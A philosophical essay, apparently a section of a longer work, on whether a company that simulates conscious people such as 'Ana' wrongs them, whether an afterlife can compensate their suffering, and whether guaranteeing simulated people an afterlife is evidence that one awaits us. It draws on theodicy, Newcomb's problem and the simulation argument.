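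The Golden Rule is hard to apply here because it is about how to treat people, and before the program starts the simulated people don't exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Most of us also think it wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable. Jeff McMahan calls this combination, neutrality about creating happy people and opposition to creating miserable ones, the asymmetry. On this view, a couple do wrong to a child if they knowingly have one with only agony ahead, but they wrong nobody by choosing not to have a happy child. If the asymmetry is right, the Golden Rule can't oblige anyone to create happy simulated people, though it might still permit it.

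Critics such as Peter Singer think the asymmetry is inconsistent. They ask why a possible child's happiness doesn't count in favour of creating it if a possible child's misery counts against. Roberts answers that a loss matters morally only if the person exists in the future where it occurs. A miserable child exists to suffer its loss, but a happy child's loss occurs only if it is never created. This shows that the two beliefs are compatible, but it probably won't persuade someone who sees happiness as a reason to create people.

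The asymmetry causes more trouble for a simulated world than for a single birth. Suppose a company plans a world of a billion people and expects one life in a hundred, or ten million in total, to be worse than nothing. If the other 990 million lives are no reason to create the world, it is unclear what could outweigh the reason not to. Taken this strictly, the asymmetry would also imply that people should stop having children, since some children will always be miserable. A defender can avoid this conclusion by holding that happy lives can offset miserable ones even though they are no reason to create anyone. Even then, a simulator has less of an excuse than parents do, because it could watch for lives going badly and step in, though doing so would make its forecasts somewhat less accurate.

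The ten million might also answer the Golden Rule's question differently from the rest of us. Even people who are glad to be alive may only mean that they want to keep the life they have, which isn't the same as thinking it was worth starting. David Benatar relies on this distinction in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the best-known defence of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, because it involves no pain, and no drawback, because nobody misses the pleasure. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is a harm whenever the life contains any pain. He adds that people tend to overrate how well their lives are going, so their gladness to be alive is weak evidence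 against him.

Benatar's argument depends on treating the absence of pain as good but the absence of pleasure as not bad when nobody exists to experience either. But if the absence of pleasure isn't bad because there is nobody to miss it, the absence of pain doesn't seem good either, because there is nobody to be relieved. Benatar defends the difference on the grounds that it explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Roberts explains the same beliefs without making every birth a harm, so we can hold both beliefs without becoming antinatalists.

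Benatar's view would have odd results for simulators. Someone could in principle design a person who never felt pain, and by Benatar's reasoning creating her wouldn't harm her, though she wouldn't be useful in a realistic wargame. Benatar also separates lives worth starting from lives worth continuing, so an antinatalist who failed to stop the company from creating Ana could still object when it tried to delete her.

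The Golden Rule supports the same objection. If we were simulated, most of us would want the simulator to keep running us after it had collected its data, which is one of the arguments for the heaven clause. A company that cites the rule when it starts running Ana can't consistently ignore it fifteen years later.

### What the maker owes

On Boonin's view, the company does nothing wrong by creating Ana as long as her life is worth living. That is a low standard, because a person could be lonely, bored and often ill and still meet it if the good in her life slightly outweighed the bad.

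Bonnie Steinbock sets a higher standard. She thinks we wrong a child by creating it with prospects below a "decent minimum", which requires a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Ana's fifteen years might meet this standard, because the standard concerns what a life contains and doesn't specify a length. It would rule out creating clerks who know only their desks.

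A good life can also include harms that the maker is responsible for. Seana Shiffrin imagines a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head, leaving you richer but still hurt. If Shiffrin is right, the company harms Ana by giving her a painful illness, even if it could not have created her without the illness and she is glad to be alive. Whether later happiness can make up for such a harm is a separate question. Critics reply that this view counts too many things as harm, since it implies that a surgeon harms a patient by cutting her open to save her life.

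Utilitarians who look only at total happiness don't mind if the company replaces Ana with an equally happy Bea. They also have no reason to prefer longer lives. If the company can pay for a billion equally good subjective years, giving eighty each to 12.5 million people is no better, on their view, than giving one each to a billion. Their view can also recommend a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

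Schwitzgebel and Garza would say that the company owes simulated people at least what we owe any person, and that it has further duties because it made them. We may not kill or enslave people to save money, even if we gave them life. This supports limits on deletion and a right to refuse, but it doesn't by itself support guaranteeing a pleasant afterlife, because nobody owes human beings one.

Meeting this standard would mean creating fewer people, as the company said at the start. But the company also assumed that what is bad must be bad for someone. A law so strict that Ana never exists can't be bad for her.

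## Whether a pleasant afterlife can make up for earlier suffering

Suppose the company does create Ana, and her first life goes badly. She has a painful bone disease for thirty years, because the company's customers want realistic forecasts, and each of those years is worth −5 to her. When she dies, the company gives her an afterlife phase of 300 years worth +2 each. If good years can cancel bad ones, she comes out well ahead:

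$$30\times(-5)+300\times 2=+450$$

This total supports the claim that her life as a whole is good, but it doesn't show that the company has compensated her for the disease or was entitled to give it to her. If the thirty painful years had been neutral and the afterlife the same, her life would have totaled +600, so the disease still leaves her 150 worse off.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives a standard definition of full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than they would have been without the loss. By that definition, the company owes Ana another 75 years at +2, on top of whatever she would have received anyway. If everyone in her world gets 300 years, her healthy neighbour gets them too, so none of those years compensate Ana for the disease. Giving an afterlife only to people who had suffered would avoid this problem, but the neighbour would then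 get nothing and might reasonably wish he had been ill too.

Even full compensation wouldn't show that the company was entitled to cause the disease. A drunk driver who pays the damages in full still shouldn't have driven. An act can also be justified and still require compensation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think the hiker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture. He is justified because he had no milder way to save his life. A surgeon can give a similar justification for cutting through a patient's breastbone to reach the heart, but not for breaking a patient's arm and paying him afterwards.

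Flynn wanted the afterlife to be extremely long. If Ana gets three million years at +2, her thirty years of disease take only 0.0025 per cent off her total. But she still suffers just as much during those years, and a longer afterlife doesn't make that suffering any more necessary.

### Heaven and horrors

Philosophers of religion have argued about this for much longer, because many believers expect heaven to follow lives that may have contained terrible suffering. Heaven is often part of theodicies, attempts to explain why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow evil.

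In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999), Marilyn McCord Adams called an evil horrendous if suffering or committing it gives a person reason to doubt that their life could be a great good to them on the whole. Her examples include slow starvation and torture that aims to destroy someone's personality. Adams thought God would have to be good to each victim individually, so benefits to other people couldn't make up for a victim's suffering.

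She also thought it wasn't enough to add pleasant things afterwards. Following the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, she distinguished balancing off an evil from defeating it. A holiday can balance off a broken leg, though the two are unrelated. Defeating an evil means making it part of a larger good that gets some of its value from including it. A writer might come to value the failure of her first novel because it taught her what she later did well. The sum for Ana can't represent this, since it adds up the value of each year separately and would give the same total if the disease came last.

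Adams believed that only God could defeat horrors. In her Christian account, God also suffered horribly, on the cross, so victims in heaven can recognise their own suffering as a point of closeness to God and won't wish it out of their lives. She meant this to explain how God could be good to a victim, not why God allowed the horror, which she thought we might be unable to understand.

A company has nothing comparable to offer. It could tell Ana that her disease improved a forecast that prevented an epidemic. Some people in her place would take comfort from that, while others would be appalled.

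In *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism* (2009), Stephen Maitzen argues against the idea that enough bliss in the afterlife justifies any earlier suffering. He calls this idea "heaven swamps everything" and says it confuses compensation with justification. If it were right, guaranteed compensation would excuse any abuse, even torture.

Maitzen's main argument in the paper goes further. Suppose God allows undeserved, involuntary suffering only if it benefits the sufferer in the end. Then we would never have to prevent such suffering, any more than we have to rescue a child from a vaccination. But we clearly do have to prevent some of it, so Maitzen concludes there is no such God.

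A good-ending guarantee doesn't have to lead to the same result. A doctor in Ana's world who knew about the afterlife would still have a good reason to cure her, because she would end up with +600 instead of +450. Maitzen's argument works against the claim that the disease itself benefits her, as a vaccination would. But it also raises a problem for full compensation. If the company adds the 75 extra years, Ana ends up with +600 whether or not she has the disease, so someone who looks only at her total has no reason to spare her. Most of us would still object to giving her the disease, so part of what is wrong with it must be something the total leaves out, such as her never having agreed to it.

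T. J. Mawson replies to Maitzen that God might allow suffering that doesn't benefit the sufferer. A simulator that says this about itself admits that it uses Ana for other people's purposes. Richard Swinburne argues that God may do so because he gives us our lives and therefore has rights over us that a stranger lacks, including a right to let us suffer for the good of others, provided that our lives are good on the whole. He thinks parents have a much smaller right of the same kind. On Swinburne's view, a total of +450 would help justify the suffering, because it would keep the simulator within the limits of its right. But the company would first need to have that right, and parents don't have a right to give a child thirty years of bone disease.

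Ivan, in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, refuses to accept a final harmony that requires the torture of even one child, however much good it brings. He says he is returning his ticket, though he is willing to suppose that the harmony will come and even that he will join in the praise when it does.

### Blaming the simulators

Theologians usually distinguish moral evils, such as murder, from natural evils, such as earthquakes and childhood cancers, which nobody seems to have caused. Natural evils are harder to reconcile with a good God, because the standard defence is that God values our freedom and we misuse it. Dainton (2018), in *Natural evil*, suggests that our world might be a simulation whose makers, not God, chose conditions that produce so much suffering. Our world would then contain so much disease because its designers put it there, just as the designers of *Grand Theft Auto*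 put so much violence in the game. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups this proposal with older attempts to blame the first humans or fallen angels, since all trace natural evils to free creatures.

Dainton holds that inflicting agony on innocent people is wrong whether their flesh is real or simulated. He also considers the objection that a good God would never permit technology that could be used to build hells. He replies in part that most simulated people might lead enjoyable and fulfilling lives. This might help explain why God, or a government, would permit simulations in general, but other people's happiness can't compensate the people in the hells.

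Dainton compares his view with that of Basilides, a second-century Gnostic teacher who held that lesser beings made our world and that the true God took pity on us and sent help. Help from a third party doesn't remove the wrongdoer's obligation. If a charity paid for Ana's afterlife, her life would be better, but the company would still owe her something.

*Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Johnson, 2011) argues that theists who claim to know that God exists are committed to thinking we probably live in a simulation, a position Johnson expects them to find very unpalatable. In a later series of blog posts, Johnson (2012) holds that an all-powerful being may allow an evil for the sake of a greater good only if the good is logically impossible without it. He argues that few theists can claim that a world without natural disasters is impossible, because most believe in heaven and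 none think it is logically impossible. A commenter objected that heaven has a different purpose, because it rewards moral choices that people have already made on earth.

The same argument applies to a company that promises an afterlife. By running 300 good years for Ana, it shows that it can simulate people without giving them bone disease. It can then defend including the disease only by saying that its customers' forecast would be inaccurate without it.

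The company might add that the disease brought out courage in Ana and compassion in her brother. Swinburne has defended natural disasters the same way. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III* (2012), Johnson replies that there must be less terrible ways to give people chances to show these virtues, and that no volunteer with Doctors Without Borders has ever been thankful for the disaster that brought them there. We would lock up a supervillain who caused earthquakes with a giant laser, even if he said he was giving us a chance to be brave.

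Johnson also thinks a maker can be at fault even if nothing goes wrong. Someone who installs puppy-killing machines at home and makes a puppy live there isn't a good person, even if the puppy happens never to be killed. By this standard, the company wrongs Ana's healthy neighbour when it exposes him to the disease at random, even though he never catches it and has no suffering for an afterlife to make up for.

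Dustin Crummett, who defends the simulation proposal against versions that blame the Fall or demons, points out that the simulators needn't have been malicious. They might not have realised that the simulated people were conscious, but they must have known it was possible, so going ahead would have been reckless. A company that puts the chance at 10 per cent can't use ignorance as an excuse either.

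Dainton, Johnson and Crummett don't discuss whether simulators owe their victims compensation. They want to explain how God could be innocent, and for that they only need the simulators to be guilty.

Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, expects simulators to be kinder than this. He argues that only a cooperative civilisation could build a simulation of our whole universe, and that cooperative societies tend to extend moral concern to more and more kinds of beings. Such simulators would prevent suffering, for example by programming the simulation to stop if the pain became unbearable. Facal admits they might think our suffering worthwhile if it taught them how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. One of his replies is that they could have used inhabitants who feel nothing.

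That reply assumes unfeeling inhabitants would produce equally good forecasts. If consciousness depends on functional organisation, a model detailed enough to predict everything Ana does may also be detailed enough to feel what she feels. Facal also doesn't consider simulators who allow suffering and try to make up for it afterwards. They would be less kind than the simulators he thinks likely, but they wouldn't be the cruel ones he presents as the alternative.

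### What would make the afterlife good for Ana

An afterlife can compensate Ana only if she is the person who gets it, which is why Flynn wanted one continuous simulation. But people change a great deal in 300 years. If we discount benefits as McMahan discounts losses, the afterlife is worth 600*c* to Ana on her deathbed, where *c* is her average connection to those years. It outweighs the 150 she lost to the disease only if *c* is more than 0.25. A company that wants to compensate Ana as she was when she was ill should therefore spend its money on the first few decades before adding more centuries.

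This discount gives an odd result for infants. A baby who dies in pain at two months has almost no psychological connection to her future, so under the discount an afterlife would be worth almost nothing to her. But if she grew up there, healthy and loved, at twenty she would surely say that she herself had benefited, and it would be strange to tell her that the good years went to somebody else.

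Eric Steinhart's *Your Digital Afterlives* (2014) examines several kinds of life after death that would require nothing supernatural. In the kind he calls promotion, a person who dies in a simulated world goes on living in the higher-level world where the simulation runs. If the company promoted Ana, she would live among the people who made her. She could question them, take them to court or work for a competitor. They could no longer switch off her surroundings, but they would have to give her some sort of body.

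Steinhart also describes revision, in which a better version of the same life is lived in a better universe. The revised Ana would start again from the beginning and never have the disease. Steinhart treats these improved versions as further lives of the same person. Even if he is right, it is hard to see revision as compensation, because the revised Ana would have no memory of being ill, and nothing in her good life would be a response to the first Ana's illness.

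In an ordinary afterlife phase, the company would have to decide whether to let Ana remember the disease. If the memories give her nightmares, erasing them would make her happier. But it would also weaken her connection to the woman who was ill, and the only person who could complain about the illness would no longer remember it. A company that feared complaints would therefore have a reason to recommend erasing the memories. Ana should make the choice herself once she is well enough, and someone should keep a copy of the memories in case she wants them back.

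She would also need to know the truth about her first life. Dainton argues that people in a shared simulation aren't badly deceived, because they have real company and can all agree that there is a table across the room. But if Ana thinks her disease was bad luck, she is wrong about something much more important, because somebody chose to put it in her world. Until she knows that, the afterlife will seem to her like a pleasant surprise, and she can't accept or reject it as compensation. Telling her then wouldn't spoil the company's forecast, which would already be finished.

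The reunions Flynn wanted require both people to have been conscious during their earlier lives. Suppose the company had saved money by making Ana's mother a scripted character who was never conscious. It could now create a conscious woman with the mother's voice, habits and memories, but Ana would be meeting someone who had only just begun to exist. Or it could tell Ana that her mother had never been conscious, which would give her a new and strange kind of grief. A company that plans to offer reunions therefore needs to decide who will be conscious before the first life starts.

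Ana would rather avoid some of the dead, including her violent ex-husband. If everyone gets a good ending, he gets one too, but his can't depend on her company.

Besides being free to leave, Ana should be able to enjoy her retirement without agreeing that the company has made up for her earlier suffering. People who settle a lawsuit usually have to give up their claim in exchange for the money. That is fair when both sides can refuse the deal, but the company controls everything Ana has, so it shouldn't require her to forgive it before she can retire.

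### Switching off the pain instead

It would be better still if Ana had never suffered. Compensating her for 30 years of pain takes 75 years of extra processing. Leaving the disease out of the simulation would avoid that, but it would make the forecast less accurate.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* how a benevolent AI might simulate a painful past without hurting anyone. Whenever someone's pain rose above a threshold, the AI would switch off their experience, leaving a zombie in Chalmers's sense until the pain eased. The person would then have bleak, false memories of the pain. Facal reports a similar idea of Bostrom's, that all our memories of suffering might be illusions the simulators gave us, though nobody can believe this while in pain.

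It isn't clear that anyone could build such a switch. If Chalmers is right that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, the AI can't remove Ana's experience while keeping her organisation. It would have to replace her during the worst hours with a simpler program that produces her groans and writes her memories. But to produce accurate groans, the program might have to work out how the pain affects her from moment to moment, and in doing so it might compute the pain itself. A cruder program would be less likely to recreate the pain, but also less accurate. If the biological naturalists are right, Ana never felt anything, so there is no experience to switch off.

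Even if the switch works, Ana would still have the false memories, and Facal points out that thinking about past pain can make a person suffer in the present. Suppose the thirty years are now neutral, because she feels none of the pain, but the memories reduce each of her 300 later years from +2 to +1.5. Her total is then +450. If she had felt the pain and had the same memories of it, her total would be +300. So the switch helps her, but leaves her well short of the +600 she would have had without the disease.

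Facal also finds it hard to see why simulators would give people false memories of pain. But a company selling forecasts would have a reason, because patients who remembered no pain wouldn't dread a relapse or campaign for better hospitals, and the simulated society would become less like the real one. In the afterlife, where that reason no longer applies, the company could offer to remove the memories or explain that they are false.

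Ana might not believe the explanation, because a company that had let her feel everything would be tempted to tell her the same story. Her memories wouldn't help her decide, since they would be equally vivid either way. The switch also wouldn't help her brother, who sat up with her at night and whose grief may never have reached the threshold.

A company that has already built an afterlife could combine it with Facal's idea of an automatic stop. As soon as Ana's pain passed the threshold, the company could move her to the afterlife and leave a scripted character to finish dying in her place. She would miss only the worst part of her first life. Her family would mourn her as they would have anyway, and would find her well when they reached the afterlife themselves. Stopping the whole simulation would also end Ana's pain, but it would interrupt everyone else's life.

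## Whether guaranteeing others an afterlife is evidence that one awaits us

An afterlife for Ana costs the company money, but Flynn thought the people who pay for it might get something in return. Ana can't tell that her world is a simulation, and perhaps her makers can't tell whether theirs is one either. If so, what they do for her might be evidence of what somebody else has arranged for them.

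### The simulation argument

Flynn started from the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. Imagine a large number of civilisations that reach roughly our stage of history, each with about the same number of people. A share *f* of them later run simulations of people at our stage, and those that do run *N* simulated populations each, on average. For every unsimulated population there are then *fN* simulated ones, so the simulated share of everyone at our stage is

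$$\frac{fN}{fN+1}$$

If one civilisation in a hundred runs such simulations and each of these simulates 900 populations, *fN* is 9 and the simulated share is 90 per cent. Bostrom thought *N* could be far larger. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If *N* were a billion, even one simulating civilisation in a million would make *fN* 1,000 and the simulated share 99.9 per cent.

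The share is therefore close to 100 per cent unless *f* is extremely small. It might be that small because nearly all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, or because nearly all the survivors don't want to. If neither is true, we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of these three possibilities is true. According to Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Bostrom recommends splitting our confidence among them, which gives about a one in three chance that we are simulated.

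We need a further principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to how confident we should be that we are simulated. Philosophers call this a self-locating credence, meaning how confident someone should be about which of several possible observers they are. Bostrom's principle is that if 90 per cent of the people who might be you are simulated, and you have no other evidence, you should be 90 per cent confident that you are simulated. Brian Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that someone with specific information about herself should rely on that instead of general proportions. For example, a smoker who knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer should stop relying on that figure once she has the results of a genetic test.

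We may have information of that kind. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, considers that our universe is more than ten billion years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. A simulator would need less computing power to fake all that empty space than to simulate it in full, so anyone who knows that the emptiness is real has good evidence of not being simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that a simulated person would see the same sky, and that we may not be entitled to claim we know the emptiness is real.

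Thomas also thinks the usual version of the argument undermines itself. What we know about computers and civilisations comes from our own world, and if our world is a simulation, we may not be able to infer much from it about the world outside. Thomas therefore asks only what we should expect if we are *not* simulated. Suppose that on that assumption there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person is then 10, and Thomas proves that the odds that we are simulated must be at least 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent or more.

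This is much higher than Bostrom's one in three, partly because of a disagreement about how to count observers. Suppose the same chances, 90 and 10 per cent, apply to what reality is like, before we ask who we are in it. The self-sampling assumption treats each of us as a random person in whichever reality exists. It gives a 9.9 per cent credence that we are simulated, because the crowded reality has a 10 per cent chance and nearly everyone in it is simulated. The self-indication assumption also weights realities by how many people in our position they contain. The crowded one contains 101 times as many, so the credence rises to 91 per cent. Critics of the self-indication assumption say it would let a philosopher tell physicists, without any experiment, that the universe must be the most crowded kind their theories allow. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends the assumption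 anyway and thinks we should consider accepting that consequence.

### From our choice to our own prospects

Flynn's argument for an afterlife adds a claim about choices. It can be put in four steps:

1. We can't tell whether we are simulated, so our credence that we have an afterlife coming should match the share of people in our position who have one.
2. Whoever is simulating us, if anyone is, probably belongs to a civilisation like ours.
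3. What we choose to do for simulated people is evidence of what civilisations like ours choose.
4. So if we adopt a good-ending guarantee, we should become more confident that one covers us.

If *fN* is 9, then 90 per cent of people in our position are simulated. If 10 per cent of simulations include an afterlife, our credence that one awaits us is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. If humanity adopts the guarantee and we conclude from this that 20 per cent of simulations include an afterlife, our credence rises to 18 per cent. A simulator's guarantee cannot help the 10 per cent of people who are unsimulated.

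The inference requires simulated people who are as unsure of their status as we are, though it doesn't require anyone to simulate us in particular. If all simulated people were taught that they were simulated and would have an afterlife, we could conclude that we weren't among them, because we were taught no such thing. Flynn therefore wanted the simulations to create uncertainty deliberately, which is hard to combine with telling people their rights.

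Flynn compared the reasoning to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. Flynn holds that Beauty should assign tails a probability of one half on Sunday and two-thirds when she wakes, though many philosophers think it should stay at one half. He thinks her credence changes because her position and information change, even though the coin does not. He then imagined Beauty as a reader of his post. In his illustrative numbers, her credence that she is simulated rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent when she reads it, to 4 per cent when people start raising money and lobbying for such simulations, and to 50 per cent when humanity switches them on.

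### Newcomb's problem

Nothing we do now can give us an afterlife. If we are simulated, our simulators have already made their plans or will make them for their own reasons. Whether we should guarantee simulated people an afterlife partly for our own sake therefore depends on whether we should make a choice because it is evidence of something good that it can't cause.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick made famous in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. You choose after the predictor has either filled the opaque box or left it empty.

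One-boxers take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they get $990,000 on average, while people who take both boxes get $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the money is either there or not, and that taking the second box adds $1,000 in both cases. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good things are likely to be given that you do it, recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory, which counts only what the act brings about, recommends taking both. Flynn also put Calvin in the title of his post, because Calvinists believe that God has already settled who will be saved, yet many try hard to live as the saved would.

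Suppose an afterlife is worth 1,000 good years to each of us, and providing one for others would mean giving up the equivalent of five. An evidential theorist who accepts the figures above says that adopting the guarantee raises our credence that an afterlife awaits us by nine percentage points, which is worth 90 years, far more than five. A causal theorist says that we would lose five years and gain nothing. Either might still vote for the guarantee because it would be good for Ana.

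Two-boxers can accept part of Flynn's argument. A two-boxer can be delighted to learn that her neighbour took only one box, because the neighbour is now probably rich. In the same way, she may become more hopeful about her own prospects when she reads that humanity has adopted the guarantee, though she shouldn't vote for it in order to feel hopeful. Flynn added that just knowing that some one-boxers want an afterlife should raise a two-boxer's credence that she will have one, because such people have a motive to build these simulations and may have done so one level up.

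Flynn also tried to persuade two-boxers who are not quite certain of their view. Nozick had suggested that one-boxers would switch if the transparent box held $900,000, and two-boxers if it held $1. A two-boxer who admits a slight chance of being wrong might therefore support the guarantee when the prize is trillions of lifetimes with her family. But this argument has the same weakness as the mugger's offer to Pascal, and it could equally support the opposite policy, since someone could imagine simulators who reward people for not making such guarantees.

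### How much one civilisation's choice tells us

The worked example assumed that our choice would double our estimate of how many simulations include an afterlife. A commenter under Flynn's post, gjm, accepted that our choices are evidence but thought them so weak that even an enthusiastic response to Flynn's idea would justify at most a tiny increase in our credence.

The more evidence our earlier estimate was based on, the smaller the increase. Suppose the 10 per cent figure is as well supported as if we had observed ten civilisations, one of which gave its simulated people an afterlife. If we do the same, counting ourselves makes it two in eleven, and our credence that an afterlife awaits us rises from 9 per cent to about 16. If the figure is as well supported as if we had observed a thousand civilisations, our credence rises only from 9 per cent to 9.1.

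Our own civilisation could be important evidence for Flynn's view, since we have observed no others, but only if the civilisations we want to know about are like ours. gjm thought our technologically powerful successors might differ from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees, and asked why they would bother with a "grotty" copy of the early twenty-first century when they could create people somewhere nicer. Civilisation might also collapse before it could run such simulations, or there might never be enough computing power. Flynn largely agreed about the collapse, but asked why people who could run such simulations and wanted to wouldn't do it.

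A civilisation may adopt a guarantee and later fail to keep it, and our own prospects depend on how many simulated people actually wake up somewhere pleasant. If a civilisation passes such a law in its first enthusiastic decade, that is some evidence about how many others pass similar laws, but much weaker evidence about how many still fund the afterlife 3,000 years later. A civilisation that had run an afterlife for centuries would be better evidence, but the people alive when it began would not live long enough to have that reassurance.

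Another commenter, V_V, compared Flynn's hope to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Some people argue that a rational player should expect an equally rational opponent to reach the same decision, and should therefore cooperate. V_V rejected this argument, saying that people confuse the prisoner's dilemma, which has two competing players, with Newcomb's problem, which has only one decision-maker.

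gjm answered that the argument doesn't claim any power over the past, only that our decision may tell us something about it. Flynn said much the same, and added that he needed some people to reason like one-boxers but didn't need them to be right. These replies protect the claim about credence. They don't protect the one-boxer's reason to act, which needs our simulators' decision to go along with ours quite closely. Two copies of one program with the same inputs will make the same choice. A parliament on Earth and an engineering firm one level up have different information, different budgets and different customers. The firm also gains nothing from our kindness to Ana, so it isn't even a player in our game.

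### What running simulations would tell us about ourselves

Flynn expected our credence that we are simulated to jump when humanity starts running simulations. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that if we were about to switch on our own simulations, that would be very strong evidence that we live in one, because it would nearly rule out the other two possibilities in his simulation argument. Thomas calls this a common line of thought and sets out to refute it.

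Suppose the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more, which run none. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. Someone who knows all this, but not which world she is in, should be 99.99 per cent confident that she is simulated. If she then discovers that people in her own world are running simulations, she can rule out the 10,000 worlds at the bottom. That leaves the unsimulated world and the 100 it runs, so her confidence should drop to 99 per cent. If the simulated worlds ran no simulations of their own, the same discovery would prove that she was unsimulated.

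In that example she already knew how the worlds were arranged. We don't, so the discovery could also teach us that simulations are more common than we thought, which would make it more likely that we are simulated. Harris's *Summary* of Thomas's paper describes someone who stumbles on a laboratory running billions of simulations. If it really is running them, this could count against her being simulated, because most simulations probably don't contain simulations. If it only appears to be running them, it is unclear what she should conclude, because the machines might be props.

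Flynn's argument depends on simulated worlds building simulated worlds of their own, which he said he hoped they would do. If nearly all of them did, finding simulations in our world would hardly be evidence against our being in one. But a simulator has to supply the computing power for every level below it, so it might not allow many.

Thomas's point affects only part of Flynn's calculation. Our credence in an afterlife is the chance that we are simulated multiplied by the share of simulations that include an afterlife. Running a simulation that guarantees an afterlife might raise that share but lower the chance that we are simulated. If the share doubled from 10 per cent to 20 while the chance fell from 90 per cent to 40, our credence would fall from 9 per cent to 8.

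### Why we aren't in heaven already

Turchin raised a different problem in a comment on Flynn's post. If simulations with long afterlives were common, people would spend most of their time in the afterlife. We should then expect to be there already, but we don't seem to be.

Suppose that either everyone lives 80 years and then has 10,000 years of afterlife, or everyone lives 80 years and that is all. We begin by thinking these equally likely. If there is an afterlife, ordinary life makes up 80 years out of 10,080, or 0.79 per cent of each person's time. If you reason as though you were at a random moment, then finding yourself in ordinary life is unsurprising without an afterlife and very surprising with one. Your credence in the afterlife falls from a half to

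$$\frac{0.5\times\frac{80}{10{,}080}}{0.5\times\frac{80}{10{,}080}+0.5\times1}\approx0.8\%$$

If you reason instead as though you were a random person, your credence stays at a half. Everyone has 80 years of ordinary life whether or not an afterlife follows, so being in the middle of yours isn't evidence either way.

We should not choose a method because we prefer its answer. Thomas notes that when people change over time, the frequencies we reason from have to take time into account, because we can be uncertain about when we are as well as who we are. That seems to support Turchin's argument. But Thomas also restricts his comparison to people living on something like twenty-first-century Earth. If we compare only moments of that kind, we don't count the afterlife, and the odds stay even.

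A test case makes the random-moment method look worse. A fair coin decides whether every baby in a hospital will live for 80 years or for one week, and the babies are able to reason about their chances. If they use the random-moment method in their first week, they will be more than 99.9 per cent sure that they are about to die. But every baby has a first week whichever way the coin lands, so it is hard to see why being in it should make them so pessimistic about a fair coin.

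Even the random-moment method weakens Flynn's argument less than the figure of 0.8 per cent suggests. That figure came from comparing a reality in which everyone has an afterlife with one in which nobody does. If instead half of all people in a single reality have one, then half of all moments of ordinary life belong to people with an afterlife coming, and somebody having such a moment can still give it even odds. The method changes the probability of an afterlife only when we are unsure what share of people have one. If we thought it equally likely that 10 per cent or 20 per cent of simulated people did, the average would be 15 per cent, and the random-moment method would reduce it to about 13.4 per cent.

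Turchin himself suggested a possible answer, that he might already be in heaven and playing a game set in our time. If people in heaven spent much of their time in such games, our being here would be less surprising. But a heaven that included as much pain as our lives do would not be the one Flynn had in mind.

### The incentive to run more of them

Anyone who wants an afterlife and accepts Flynn's argument has a reason to want more simulations. One commenter extended this to a man who knows that he will be fired tomorrow unless he has one-in-a-thousand luck. He runs a million simulations of himself just as he is now, all of whom get that luck, and concludes that he is almost certainly one of them and that his job is safe. The simulated men are right about this, but the man who started the program still gets fired.

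Flynn's plan doesn't use exact copies, so the evidence it gives for our own afterlife is even less direct. We aren't in any of the populations we simulate, whether we run nine or 9,000. Running more can make us more hopeful only if it is evidence that other civilisations also run many simulations.

A longer afterlife also reduces the number of people who can be simulated. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred runs simulations, and each of these has a fixed budget, enough for 900 populations with no afterlife. If they all add 10,000 years to an 80-year life, each person takes 126 times as much processing, and *N*, the number of populations each can run, falls to about seven. Only 6.7 per cent of people in our position would then be simulated and have an afterlife. If they add just 80 years, *N* is 450 and the share rises to 82 per cent. Someone who mainly wanted to be confident of *some* afterlife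 would therefore prefer every simulator to offer a short one. The long afterlife still has a much greater expected length, at about 667 years compared with 65.

Worse, the incentive is to simulate people who suffer. A simulated world can be evidence about ours only if life there is like life here, so its people have to get bone cancer and lose their children without knowing that anyone is responsible. A civilisation that created billions of such lives to feel better about dying would be using those people, whatever it gave them afterwards. By Flynn's reasoning, it should also suspect that it was itself created by someone willing to use people this way.

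The argument so far assumes that the simulators pay no attention to what we do. If they were watching, guaranteeing others an afterlife might cause them to give us one, so two-boxers would also have a reason to make the guarantee. Hanson suggests in *How To Live In A Simulation* that our descendants might like to play a moral God, rewarding and punishing simulated people for how they lived. If so, we might be rewarded for treating our own simulated people well. But it is hard to know what such simulators would approve of. Hanson also thinks they might keep people for being entertaining, or run a party for one night and erase the guests still inside once the person they made it for had left.

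### The risk of being switched off

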